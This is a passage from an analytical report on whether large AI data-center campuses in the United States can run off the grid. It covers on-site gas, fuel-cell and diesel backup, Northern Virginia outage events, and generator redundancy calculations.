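Amazon says GW Ranch, in Pecos County, Texas, will move to grid service "as interconnection timelines allow", which doesn't commit it to a date. The project looks real, since Thomas found land clearing in a satellite image from July 24 and Amazon had filed state construction permits for three data center buildings.

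Amazon's record makes its plan to connect to the grid believable. Until this year, it ran all its data centers on grid power. EnergyTech's *Cloud in Front of the Meter* described its cloud business as deeply committed to working with utilities. In March, Kerry Person, a vice president in that business, told an energy conference in Houston that the move behind the meter was "a bad outcome for the industry", according to Argus Media's *Behind-the-meter buildouts hurt grid* (2026). He blamed the grid for not keeping up with demand. Less than five months later, Amazon confirmed that it had bought GW Ranch.

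But the grid may not be able to supply the whole campus. The air permit lists a nominal delivered output of 5 GW, along with the 7.65 GW nameplate capacity. Even the 5 GW is more than the 4.2 GW RAND considers the practical limit for grid power at any one American site by 2030. If Amazon builds the campus to full size, the campus will probably still need some of its own generation at peak for years after it connects to the grid.

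Meta's El Paso plant has a clearer timetable. For its first five years, its 813 small gas generators of 450 kilowatts each will supply only Meta's data center, with no connection to the grid. After that, Thomas expects the local utility, El Paso Electric, to seek approval to connect the plant. The utility proposed the $473 million plant, and Meta would pay all the costs during the five-year "bridge period", according to Energy Central's *El Paso Electric proposes $473 million gas plant to power Meta*. The city council voted unanimously to intervene in the case because it was worried about what would happen to the plant after that period.

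The evidence that Meta's data center in Bowling Green, Ohio, will later connect to the grid is indirect. Williams is building an islanded gas plant for it, but the site is within a few hundred feet of a large substation owned by the utility FirstEnergy. In a January 2025 letter, Meta also told local policymakers that it would pay for substations and transmission lines that would directly benefit the data center. Thomas concludes that Meta will eventually connect, which seems likely. But the letter is almost two years old, and Meta may have written it before deciding to generate its own power.

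Williams will supply Bowling Green under a ten-year agreement. If the ten years begin when the plant starts in 2027, Meta will pay for it until about 2037, even if the campus gets a grid connection well before then.

### Project Jupiter

Oracle is developing Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, for OpenAI. The campus has about 1.3 GW of planned IT power. In a handout, Project Jupiter (2025) promised a microgrid that would "independently power the site" with electricity generated there rather than drawn from the public grid.

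Oracle was less clear later, in July. It called the power plant "completely disconnected from the grid" but also described a new substation that could provide limited backup power in an emergency (Oracle, 2026). It added that it would love to connect the plant and send surplus electricity to the region. If the substation gives the campus a working grid connection, even just for emergencies, the campus will be islandable rather than off-grid.

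The power plant has also changed a great deal. In November 2025, the developers applied to build two gas plants, each with an emissions cap just below the 250-ton threshold for a full federal review. Holbrook and colleagues report that one of them could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but its requested cap was 248.9 tons. To stay within that cap at the same emissions rate, it could have produced only 48 percent of its maximum annual output. State regulators doubted that they could enforce caps so close to the threshold, and the public submitted about 7,155 comments.

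On April 27, the developers withdrew both applications. The same day, Oracle (2026) announced that up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy would replace the turbines and the planned diesel generators. The fuel cells should emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, so pollution limits would restrict continuous operation much less.

The developers still need an air permit for them. The state had scheduled a hearing for September 14, but the New Mexico Supreme Court stopped the process in August. KANW (2026) reported that the environmental group New Energy Economy had argued that a hearing was premature because the project's gas pipeline didn't have its own approvals. The court rejected two challenges on September 17 and let the process resume, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026).

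In October, the developers revised the design again. They proposed an enforceable cap on the fuel cells' output, which they said would cut permitted emissions by about 35 percent without reducing the planned computing, according to Ashraf in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*. The power plant's developer gave up its right to a state decision by November 23 rather than risk a denial, which could have forced it to start over.

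Project Jupiter's developer and the state of New Mexico asked to cancel a December 7 public hearing on the project, without proposing a new date. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reported in November that the finished buildings had no power. Governor-elect Deb Haaland plans to pause large data center development on her first day in office. It isn't clear whether the pause would stop a campus that is already partly built.

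Under the October design, the campus would use 1,600 MW of the 2,462 MW installed. Opponents ask why Oracle would install 862 MW more than it needs. The most likely reason is reliability, because a campus without diesel generators or a full grid connection needs spare fuel cells to cover repairs and failures. About 35 percent of the plant would be spare, compared with 30 percent in the 200 MW example from Pandey and colleagues.

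However, the spare capacity might not provide much electricity for the region. If the permit limits output to 1,600 MW, the campus could need nearly all of it when the computers are busiest. Cooling and losses would raise its 1,300 MW of IT power to 1,560 MW, at the ratio Epoch AI uses for efficient sites. Oracle could export more when computing demand was low.

Fuel is the other obstacle. The planned Green Chile pipeline is nearly 18 miles long and was due to enter service on August 15, 2026. New Mexico's land commissioner twice refused to let it cross state land, and the pipeline company moved the date to February 1, 2027. KANW's *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review* (2026) reports that in October the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told FERC that the campus "in its current form cannot function without the pipeline". He wants the federal review to include the data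 center's own emissions.

Twelve other states have urged FERC to approve the pipeline, and FERC's staff found that it would have no significant environmental effects, according to WWNR's *McCuskey Leads 12-State Coalition Supporting New Mexico Pipeline Project*. But Holbrook and colleagues calculated in September that meeting the February date would require a FERC order within two months. BIC Magazine's *FERC approves Sabine Pass LNG expansion, four other natural gas projects* lists the five gas projects FERC approved in November, and Green Chile isn't one of them.

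Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028, but that was before the latest permit delay, so Jupiter could easily start later. New Mexico law gives Jupiter a reason to keep making its own power once it starts. Cleanview explains that a 2025 law effectively exempts self-supplied microgrids from the state's clean energy requirements until 2035.

### Google's campuses in Texas and Wyoming

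Google's Goodnight campus in Armstrong County, Texas, which Crusoe is building, is not entirely off-grid. Holbrook and colleagues describe its 930 MW of gas turbines as off-grid, and the turbines may be, but in June Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues listed two agreements for the campus to take up to 525.5 MW through a shared grid connection. The amounts in those agreements match those for the two Armstrong County data centers that Texas regulators approved beside a wind farm.

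Goodnight probably needs both the grid and its gas plant. It should have about 1 GW of IT power, which would require around 1.2 GW in total at an efficient operator such as Google. The gas plant's nameplate capacity is only 933 MW. If the grid were disconnected and every turbine were running, the plant could support about 780 MW of IT power, but only if the campus's wiring lets it supply the buildings that normally take power through the shared connection.

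By June, Google had confirmed its partnership with Crusoe but hadn't publicly committed to buying the gas plant's power. Google could still change how much of the campus runs on gas.

Crusoe is also developing Project Jade in Wyoming with the pipeline company Tallgrass. Thomas reports that Jade will combine up to 900 MW of Bloom fuel cells with about 1.8 GW of gas turbines. Holbrook and colleagues write that Google will install 900 MW of Bloom fuel cells and more than 1 GW of gas turbines in Wyoming. These are probably the same project, so a national total shouldn't include both. Jade has approval to grow to 10 GW. Neither account describes its plans for a grid connection, so an estimate of permanently off-grid computing should leave it out for now.

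### Permanent islands and projects without a tenant

Monarch is the strongest candidate for a large campus that stays off the grid. Its developer ordered 2 GW of Caterpillar piston engines in January, for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027. Microsoft and the cloud company Nscale have signed a deal for 1.35 GW of the campus's first phase. Thomas reports that the campus will generate all its power on site, with large batteries to handle sudden changes in load.

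The campus may not open on time. Each engine produces roughly 2 MW, so the plant needs about a thousand of them, and nobody has installed that many engines of this type at a data center. If some engines arrive late, the developer could open part of the campus with those it has, but it couldn't replace the missing power with utility power, as the developer of a grid-connected campus might.

Joule also plans to keep its Utah campus off the grid, but the campus has no tenant. The developer has ordered 4 GW of Caterpillar engines and wants 1.4 GW running by 2027, 5.8 GW by 2029 and 12 GW by 2032. The first 455 MW of equipment should be available by the end of this year, before there are any buildings to use it. A future tenant could insist on a grid connection, so Joule's plan is much less firm than Monarch's.

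Fermi America's Project Matador, in Texas, has less equipment for its size. Thomas found that the company had bought three used gas turbines with a combined output of 135 MW, a used steam turbine, and six unused gas turbines with a combined rating of 478 MW. Even if the steam turbine raises the output of the used set to a little over 200 MW, all the turbines together would supply only about 4 percent of the planned 17 GW. Fermi also plans four nuclear reactors, which are years away from a permit. The project had stalled by June for lack of a tenant, according to Cleanview.

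Developers of stalled projects can still find customers. In August, Amazon confirmed that it was in talks with the developers of Homer City, the 4.5 GW gas project in Pennsylvania.

### New purchases by Anthropic and SpaceX

*SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI* (Cybernews, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in late September Anthropic took over commitments for 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators from OnePWR Solutions for about $3.4 billion. Both companies declined to comment, but the investment bank Piper Sandler disclosed that it had advised OnePWR on a $3.4 billion sale to "a frontier AI lab", which strongly supports the report.

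Nobody has said publicly where the generators will go. About two weeks before the purchase, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's main Texas campus would have more than 1.5 GW of off-grid generation. The 1.7 GW could be for that campus, another one, or several, so adding it to the Texas figure might count the same generators twice.

If Anthropic ends up owning the generators, it could also use them at a campus that is waiting for a grid connection, then move them to another campus when the connection arrives. The purchase therefore doesn't show that Anthropic plans to keep any campus off the grid permanently.

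SpaceX has proposed a $24 billion gas power plant and "super-compute facility" in Texas. Brownsville's city commission will hold a public hearing on December 9, but regulators haven't approved anything, and SpaceX hasn't published the plant's size or the amount of computing. Musk said in August that his companies were adding solar power but would need gas for several more years. He also said making turbine blades in-house could bring new turbines online up to 18 months sooner. That would speed up the plant's construction, but it doesn't show whether the site would connect to the grid.

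### How many projects plan to stay off the grid?

The most direct published estimate is about 20 percent, from Aamir Paul, a president at the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric, who spoke on the same Houston panel as Person on March 24. Argus Media reported that Paul said Schneider was tracking 40 GW of behind-the-meter projects, of which 80 percent had stated plans to connect to the grid and 20 percent had stated plans to stay off it.

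If the percentages refer to capacity, about 8 GW would stay off the grid. If they refer to the number of projects, the capacity could be much larger or smaller. They are also based on what developers said in March, and plans can change when a tenant arrives or a utility offers an earlier connection date.

The large campuses in this section give a similar result if projects without tenants are left out. GW Ranch, Jupiter, Goodnight, Jade, Monarch, El Paso and Bowling Green have 16.4 GW of planned generation, and the off-grid share is Monarch's 2 GW, or 12 percent. But adding the full 12 GW of Joule raises that share to 49 percent. A tracker's estimate of the off-grid share can therefore depend mostly on how it counts one or two speculative campuses.

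Other figures cover on-site power supply, but a data center can get all its power on site and still keep a grid connection for emergencies. Occam Edge tracks 12 projects, with 10.6 GW of announced capacity, that use on-site power as their main supply, according to Axios. In a survey by Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells for on-site power, data center companies expected about a third of data centers to use only on-site power in 2030, APMdigest reported.

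The 20 percent figure is a reasonable estimate of developers' stated intentions. It doesn't measure the share of computing that could run without the grid, because many campuses that connect to it will keep their power plants.

### What happens to a power plant when the grid arrives

The main reasons to connect are reliability and cost. Ed Baine, president of Dominion Energy Virginia, told the Houston panel that "grid-connected is always better" for data centers and for other customers. His company sells grid power, but engineers have good reasons to agree with him. An off-grid campus has to own enough spare machines to cover every failure, while a grid spreads the cost of spares over many customers.

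In July, an off-grid data center in Virginia lost power from its gas turbines for 24 hours and had to run on diesel generators, Axios reported. A large enough grid connection would have given it another source of power.

Running the plant continuously also wears it out. Holbrook and colleagues cite Caterpillar's example of an engine that needs an overhaul of its upper parts after 20,000 hours and a major overhaul after 80,000. At 8,000 hours a year, the first comes after two and a half years and the second after ten. A campus that waits five years for the grid would have to do the smaller overhaul twice. The operator also needs crews and spare parts throughout.

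Paul argued that plants built as temporary bridges could become permanent. Once developers have permits and have paid for the equipment, they have less reason to stop using it. But he called permanent islands that run on fossil fuels "not practical or good".

The economics support his prediction. By the time the grid connection arrives, the operator has already paid for the plant, so switching would save money only if grid power, including any new fixed charges, cost less than the plant's fuel and maintenance. The gas contract at Nexus Hubbard works out to about 8,300 cubic feet per megawatt-hour, so at an assumed gas price of $3 per thousand cubic feet, fuel would cost about $25 per megawatt-hour. A long contract like the one at Bowling Green makes switching even less attractive if the customer has to keep paying for the plant after switching.

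Both arguments can be right, because an operator can connect to the grid and keep its own power plant. I expect most of the largest campuses to do both, since the grid connection may be too small for the full load and even a short outage costs a lot of revenue.

Holbrook and colleagues list four possible uses for a campus's power plant after the campus connects to the grid: it can remain the main supply, become backup, export power to the grid, or move elsewhere. If the plant remains the main supply and the grid serves as backup, the campus loses little of its independence, but it still needs controls that let it disconnect safely and keep running.

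A campus whose power plant becomes backup can also run without the grid, but only while the plant is large enough to carry the load. Once operators have grid power, they may add chips until the load exceeds the plant's capacity, as happened at Abilene.

Exporting surplus power earns money from spare capacity. It also keeps the generators running, so a plant that can cope with a sudden loss of exports is ready to supply the campus alone.

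A campus can no longer run without the grid if its generators are moved elsewhere and not replaced. Rented or trailer-mounted generators are the easiest to move. At Colossus 1, most of the turbines were removed after the utility expanded its supply. Owners have less reason to move generators from a campus like GW Ranch, because the grid may not be able to supply its full load.

Whether a campus has backup generators is a weak clue to whether its owner plans to connect it to the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues find that developers who expect a grid connection within about two years tend to install backup generators from the start. Those who expect to wait much longer often skip them, saving about $1 million per megawatt, because the main plant already has spare units. The clue is weak because some operators now leave backup generators out of grid-connected data centers too.

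Who owns the generators may matter more than the equipment itself. At El Paso, the utility could eventually use the 813 generators to serve its other customers. Meta's data center would still be next to a plant large enough to have supplied it for five years, but Meta might no longer have first claim on the power in a regional shortage.

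## How long could grid-supplied data centers run on backup power?

A conventional data center with full fuel tanks could run for about two days after losing the grid, and some could run for four. After that, it would need regular fuel deliveries. At least one of the largest new AI campuses would lose power to its chips almost immediately because its owner chose not to buy backup power for them.

### From batteries to diesel

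When grid voltage drops or disappears, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over almost instantly. Most UPSs are banks of batteries with electronics that switch the load to them. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes large units that each serve 2 to 5 MW and small units of 3 to 4 kW in the server racks. Some sites instead use a flywheel, which keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts.

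The batteries only have to last until the diesel generators are running, so they usually hold a few minutes of energy. Bigger batteries for the servers alone wouldn't help much, because the cooling equipment needs power too. A rack at Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta campus draws about 140 kilowatts, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), and nearly all of that turns into heat.

Diesel generators at large sites are typically 2 to 4 MW each. An Amazon data center in Manassas, Virginia, has 93 of them with a combined capacity of about 230 MW, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*. Virginia DEQ (2025), the state's environmental regulator, notes that most data centers have two more generators than they need.

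### How much fuel is two days?

Latitude Media reports that generators can run for up to 96 hours on fuel stored on site. Experts cited in Bisnow's *Why Using Diesel Generators At Virginia Data Centers Poses 'A Real Risk'* say tanks typically need refilling every 48 hours if the generators run constantly.

Enchanted Rock's *The Diesel Dilemma Series* estimates that a 500 MW data center needs about 1.7 million gallons of diesel to run for 48 hours, or 71 gallons per megawatt-hour. At that rate, a 100 MW site, which uses 4,800 megawatt-hours in 48 hours, would burn 340,000 gallons. Enchanted Rock sells gas generators that compete with diesel, but its estimate is realistic. A gallon of diesel contains about 40 kilowatt-hours of energy, so the estimate implies that the generators convert about 35 percent of it into electricity, which is normal for diesel generators.

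The table applies the same rate to larger sites, with an assumed 7,500 gallons per tanker truck. The largest load is the estimated peak at Amazon's New Carlisle campus, whose backup capacity isn't public.

| Load | Diesel for 48 hours (gallons) | Truckloads | One truck every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 340,000 | 45 | 64 minutes |
| 500 MW | 1.7 million | 227 | 13 minutes |
| 1,240 MW | 4.2 million | 562 | 5 minutes |

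Few data centers run at peak power for two days straight. Epoch AI gives a range of 60 to 80 percent of peak for average consumption, and at that rate a supply that lasts 48 hours at peak would last 60 to 80 hours.

Operators sign refueling contracts, but the terms are mostly private, so outsiders can't check how many customers rely on the same trucks. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* argues that keeping a 500 MW site supplied during an outage is nearly impossible. That seems too strong for a single site with clear roads and a working fuel depot nearby, since several trucks can unload at once. The claim is much more convincing for a regional blackout, when hospitals and dozens of other data centers would want the same fuel. Even with enough fuel, standby engines aren't built to run for months.

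### The Northern Virginia events

Large numbers of data centers in Northern Virginia have switched to their own power at least three times since 2024. PJM gives these dates and amounts.

| Date | What failed | Load that left the grid | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2024 | A lightning arrester on a 230-kilovolt line | About 1,500 MW | 60 to 70 |
| February 17, 2025 | A high-voltage line | About 1,500 MW | About 40 |
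| July 22, 2026 | A mechanical part on a 230-kilovolt line | About 3,800 MW | Not public |

NERC investigated the 2024 event but didn't publish a count of data centers. *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей*, a Russian trade report from ServerNews, puts the number at 60. The Wall Street Journal reported about 70, as quoted in alchristie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, which also quotes the figure for 2025.

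In 2024, after the arrester failed, automatic switches tried several times to put the line back in service, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second. But many data centers are set to move to backup after a certain number of dips, typically three within a minute, and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. The data centers' own equipment, not the utility's, then took about 1,260 MW off the grid, and that load didn't return for hours.

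The 2026 event began with a single fault. About 2,970 MW of data center load switched away from the grid, which raised the voltage on the remaining network. The high voltage then caused another 1,099 MW to switch away.

These events are good evidence that the transfer to backup works on a large scale. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, says a facility typically keeps computing through the transfer without losing a transaction. But grid operators measured only the load that left the grid, so they could not tell whether some servers crashed during the switch.

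The events are much weaker evidence about how long data centers could run on backup power. The grid was still working nearby, so operators could return to it when they were ready, and fuel depots had power. If the July 2026 outage had continued, those 3,800 MW of data centers would have needed about 860 truckloads of diesel a day.

The off-grid Virginia data center is better evidence because it had no grid to return to. When its gas turbines failed in July, it ran on diesel for 24 hours, which is only half of a typical 48-hour reserve.

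Transfers like these should become less common. Since August, Texas has required large new loads to stay connected through brief faults, and PJM expects national standards on this in 2027. Data centers would still need their backup equipment for real outages.

### How much backup does the United States have?

Diesel generators at American data centers had a combined capacity of about 55 GW in 2024, up from 20 GW in 2018, according to the Better Data Center Project's *Diesel Generators at Data Centers*. Virginia alone had issued permits for 27 GW by the end of 2025, though operators may not have installed all of it.

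The federal estimate is lower. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Orders to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026) puts unused backup generation nationwide at more than 35 GW. That figure also covers retail chains and industrial sites, according to Energy Central's *US Eyes Diesel Generators to Meet Growing AI Power Demand*, so it should be higher than an estimate for data centers alone. The department may have left out generators it didn't think it could call on, but it doesn't explain its method in the announcement.

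If the 55 GW figure is right, data centers as a group have enough generators to produce more than twice the power they normally draw. They used about 200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 23 GW. Spare units account for some of the difference. Operators also size generators for a building's peak demand, and many buildings aren't full.

This surplus doesn't help an AI campus that has no generators of its own, because a backup generator normally serves only the building beside it. Neither estimate separates AI from other computing, so multiplying 55 GW by AI's share of data center power would give a misleading answer.

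### Emergency orders and permit limits

The federal government came close to deliberately testing this equipment during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, when the Department of Energy gave grid operators emergency authority over backup generators at data centers and other large sites. The department's *Order No. 202-26-06* let PJM require those generators to run as a last resort before cutting off other customers. It exempted hospitals, gas pipelines, water plants and other critical facilities.

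PJM wrote in its *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) that it didn't expect to use the power. A PJM representative later said that no data centers in the zone that includes Northern Virginia had needed to switch to their generators, according to Mountain Media News. Some may have run them anyway. Virginia doesn't require data centers to report it, according to e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*.

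The only large use of backup power the government reported was in Florida on February 2, when more than 100 organizations supplied about 300 MW, an average of less than 3 MW each, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026). The department's example was a chain of grocery stores.

In May, PJM applied for more direct control, asking that utilities be able to disconnect data centers from the grid so that they would transfer to backup automatically (PJM, 2026). The Department of Energy issued new backup orders in May, June and July. ServerNews reports that PJM warned data centers during the summer heat that it might ask them to switch to backup, but never asked them to. A deliberate cutoff lasting a day or more would be much better evidence of how long data centers can run on backup than any of the accidental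 transfers so far.

Air-quality rules probably wouldn't stop the generators in a blackout. Federal rules set no hourly limit for emergencies but allow certain engines only 100 hours a year for non-emergency use, according to Sidley's *EPA Clarifies Rules for Backup Generator Use* (2025). Generators may also be allowed to run for up to 50 hours to support the local grid, under guidance from EPA (2025). State permits can be stricter.

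The definition of an emergency therefore matters if someone disconnects a data center while the grid is still working. If the disconnection didn't count as an emergency, the site could run its generators for only 100 hours a year, or a little over four days. Most sites would run out of stored fuel before reaching that limit. The January orders avoided this problem by letting operators run generators for as long as needed despite emissions limits, according to Bisnow's *US lets grids tap data centers for power*.

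### Fairwater Atlanta and the case for less backup

Some newer AI campuses have less backup than older data centers, and Fairwater Atlanta is the clearest example. Microsoft says it could forgo on-site generation and UPS systems for the graphics processors (GPUs) there because grid power at the site is highly reliable. The company also left out the usual second power path to each rack.

Microsoft says the site can achieve 99.99 percent availability at the cost of 99.9 percent. That allows an average of about 53 minutes without power a year, but a site could also meet that average by running for a decade without an outage and then losing power for almost nine hours.

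Diesel generators cost around $1,000 per kilowatt, according to Latitude Media, so covering Fairwater's estimated peak of 760 to 890 MW would cost roughly $800 million before any spares. At the rental rates Pandey and colleagues give, the campus's computing brings in about $7 billion a year, or $800,000 an hour. Losing 53 minutes a year would cost about $700,000. Even if restarting the machines made each outage ten times as expensive, the generators would take more than a century to pay for themselves.

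That calculation assumes the grid stays as reliable as it has been. It also leaves out any value in being able to run through a rare, long blackout, which is what matters here.

Fairwater has some energy storage, but Microsoft describes it as a way to smooth the power swings that large AI jobs cause. The company hasn't said whether the storage could keep the GPUs running through even a brief dip. That ability would be useful because a 230-kilovolt line supplies the campus, according to Lockwood, and faults on lines of that voltage set off two of the three Virginia events.

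Microsoft's statement covers only the GPUs, so storage, networking and control systems may still have backup. In an outage, the campus could protect its data and keep its operators informed while doing almost no AI computing. The campus also shouldn't be treated as representative of all new AI sites, because data center developers in Virginia are still getting permits for large numbers of diesel generators, and the backup arrangements at most frontier campuses aren't public.

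### Why training can wait

Leaving out backup power makes more sense for training than for serving users. A large training run can use thousands of GPUs together, and a power failure stops all of them. Developers limit the lost work by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and the other values needed to continue training. When power returns, they load the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done after it.

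If a developer saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a sudden outage destroys 15 minutes of work on average. A UPS could keep the system running long enough to save a final checkpoint, but that would preserve only those few minutes of work. Training still stops until power returns, so a two-day outage delays the run by two days, plus the time to restart.

Live service has less room for delay. When power fails, the GPUs stop partway through the answers they are generating, and an AI agent in the middle of a long task may lose some of its work. The operator can send new requests to another campus only if that campus has power and spare chips. A regional blackout may shut down several campuses at once and shift their users to the same remaining sites.

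Fairwater is used for training, but its network also supports OpenAI and Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to TechInformed, and Microsoft designed it to move different kinds of work between sites. If Atlanta lost power, Microsoft could pause training at another site and use those chips to answer users. Customers might notice very little, even with all of Atlanta's roughly 769,000 H100-equivalents offline.

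## Would on-site plants keep working if the grid went down?

An on-site plant would probably keep working if only its own campus lost its grid connection and the plant had suitable batteries and enough spare generators. A regional blackout is more likely to stop it, because parts of the gas system run on grid electricity, and a gas plant without stored fuel stops once the pipeline pressure falls too low.

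### Holding the frequency steady

A generator's rotation speed sets the frequency of its current. When the load rises, the extra power comes at first from the rotor's kinetic energy, so the rotor slows and the frequency falls. A control called a governor then gives the engine more fuel. The rotor's inertia, its resistance to changes in speed, gives the governor time to act.

A large grid spreads each change in load across thousands of generators, but a plant disconnected from the grid must absorb it with a few dozen or a few hundred. AI training makes this harder because thousands of chips compute at the same moment and then pause together to exchange data. COMPASS Research Consortium's *On-Site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers*, a University of Texas white paper, describes a training run whose demand swung by up to 60 percent between idle and peak.

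Holbrook and colleagues report that the load at Colossus 1 jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Swings like these can match the natural frequency at which a turbine's shaft twists, and the repeated twisting wears the shaft out. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla Megapack batteries to smooth the load. *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life* (Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a second kind of wear, in which turbine blades vibrate when the machine runs off its normal frequency. Tesla, which sells the batteries, helped fund that study.

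*Profile Screening and Frequency-Secure Operating Limit Derivation for Data Center Microgrids* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large a sudden change in load one small generator can handle. The simulated generator was a diesel set rated at 2.5 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a unit close to megawatts). Its frequency had to stay between 59.4 and 60.6 hertz and change by no more than 1 hertz per second. The largest sudden load change within those limits was 192 to 381 kilowatts, or about 8 to 15 percent of the rating, depending on the generator's inertia and controls.

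For a pause followed by a restart, the limit fell to 135 to 282 kilowatts, because the governor could still be correcting the first change when the second came. Large turbines have different limits, but a load that swings by a third or more is far outside this range.

In *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers*, Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi (2026) simulated an off-grid campus whose load repeatedly dropped from 300 MW to about 200 MW. Eight 40 MVA turbines had enough rated capacity but let the frequency reach 61.5 hertz. Adding two turbines helped, but Ghosh and colleagues still advise against running AI training on turbines alone unless software smooths the load.

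They got much better results from four turbines and 200 MVA of batteries and solar panels with grid-forming inverters. An inverter turns direct current into alternating current. A grid-forming inverter sets its own voltage and frequency, while a grid-following one matches a voltage and frequency that already exist. The large swings continued when they instead added 50 MVA of grid-following batteries and solar panels to nine turbines.

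Many on-site plants will have batteries. Liberty Energy's chief financial officer said in July that battery power averages half of gas capacity across its data center clients, according to Holbrook and colleagues. But a satellite image can show rows of batteries without showing which kind of inverter they use, so it can't establish whether the campus could run without the grid.

### Switching over, short circuits and dead starts

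Ghosh and colleagues also simulated a grid-connected campus losing the grid. Batteries and solar picked up the 300 MW load, and two turbines joined a second later. Voltage dipped by only about 3 percent, and frequency rose no higher than 60.3 hertz.

The test was easy, though, because the load was steady and the turbines joined almost at once. A cold start takes a turbine about ten minutes, according to the same paper. The two turbines could supply at most 80 MW, so the batteries and solar would have had to supply the other 220 MW for as long as the outage lasted. The simulation is evidence that switching to on-site power can work, but it covers only seconds.

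The table combines figures from Ghosh and colleagues, Holbrook and colleagues, and Pandey and colleagues.

| Equipment | Time to start | Current into a short circuit | Main difficulty on an island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas engines | 30 seconds to 10 minutes | 5–10 times normal | Many units to maintain |
| Aircraft-type turbines | 5–10 minutes | 5–10 times normal | Shaft wear, and higher emissions at low load |
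| Industrial turbines | About 20 minutes | 5–10 times normal | Same, with a slower start |
| Combined-cycle plants | 30 minutes or more | 5–10 times normal | Large units, so spares are expensive |
| Fuel cells | Not advertised | 1.2–2 times normal | Need help with sudden load changes |
| Batteries | About a tenth of a second | 1.2–2 times normal | Usually hold a few hours of energy |

A conventional circuit breaker trips when a short circuit causes a surge of current. Engines and turbines produce a large surge, but the inverters that connect batteries, solar panels and fuel cells limit theirs. If a campus disconnected from the grid has only inverters, its breakers might not trip, and a short circuit in one building could damage equipment or shut down the whole campus. Operators can add synchronous condensers, which are generators that spin without an engine driving them and supply inertia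 and short-circuit current. Ghosh and colleagues also ran their 300 MW load on grid-forming batteries and solar alone and kept the frequency between 59.9 and 60.25 hertz, but that test varied the load and did not include a short circuit.

Holbrook and colleagues report that turbine combustors keep emissions low only above about half of rated load, or 35 percent with upgrades. A sudden pause in training can drop the load below that level, so an operator may need batteries to comply with the air permit as well as to protect the turbine shafts.

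Fuel cells at gigawatt scale are the least proven. They handle sudden changes in load with supercapacitors, which store a little energy but release it very quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the 2.45 GW plant at Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest precedent is 58 MW. Pandey and colleagues report that Bloom has said its fuel cells need no extra equipment for load swings, but this may just mean that Bloom builds the supercapacitors in.

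If the whole plant stops, the operator has to restart it without outside electricity. Engines and turbines need power for starters, pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. A battery can supply that power, or a few small diesel generators can, as at Meta's Socrates South plant. The operator must then reconnect the campus in steps small enough for the running generators to handle.

Haggi and Morankar (2026), in *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, plan for batteries near the computers to smooth the load and separate ones near the generators to hold energy for black start and for the minutes it takes a spare turbine to start. A single battery doing both jobs might be nearly empty from smoothing the load when a turbine failed.

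### How many spare generators does an island need?

Suppose a campus has a 1,000 MW load and generators of 50 MW each. Twenty of them can carry the load if they all work. Suppose also that each one is available 95 percent of the time and that they fail independently. The chance that exactly k out of n generators are down is then

C(n, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k generators from n. With 24 generators, the campus has full power when no more than four are down, so we add the chances for k = 0 through 4 and get 99.4 percent.

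| Generators | Nameplate (MW) | Share of time with full power | Hours a year without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 35.8% | 5,620 |
| 22 | 1,100 | 90.5% | 831 |
| 24 | 1,200 | 99.40% | 52 |
| 25 | 1,250 | 99.88% | 11 |
| 26 | 1,300 | 99.98% | 2 |

The first few spare generators add most of the reliability. The campus would be short of power almost two thirds of the time with exactly 20 generators, but with 26 it would have enough power more often than the American grid's average of 99.93 percent of the time.

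Most power shortages would also be small. In the 24-generator plant, exactly five generators would be down in about 84 percent of the hours with a shortage. The plant would then be 50 MW short, and the operator could keep 95 percent of the load running if the controls shed the rest quickly enough.

Plants with larger generators need more spare capacity. A plant with five 400 MW turbines can carry the load with three of them, which gives the same 99.88 percent as 25 small generators but requires 2,000 MW of nameplate capacity instead of 1,250. Pandey and colleagues estimate that the Shackelford County campus, with hundreds of engines of about 4 MW, has only 10 to 17 percent extra capacity for redundancy, on top of what it needs for cooling on the hottest days.

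### Why generators fail together

The calculation assumes that generators fail independently. In a real plant, they share a gas line, switchgear, control software and weather, and they are often the same model with the same flaws.

Spare generators don't help if a shared failure stops them all. If the gas line to the 26-generator plant were out for one day each year, availability would fall from 99.98 to about 99.7 percent, and adding a 27th generator would make no noticeable difference. The off-grid data center in Virginia lost roughly that much availability in July, when its turbines stopped for 24 hours.

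Hot weather reduces every turbine's output at once, on the afternoons when cooling needs the most power. Pandey and colleagues say a 200 MW site that would normally need nine 30 MW turbines may need ten or eleven in the American Southwest.

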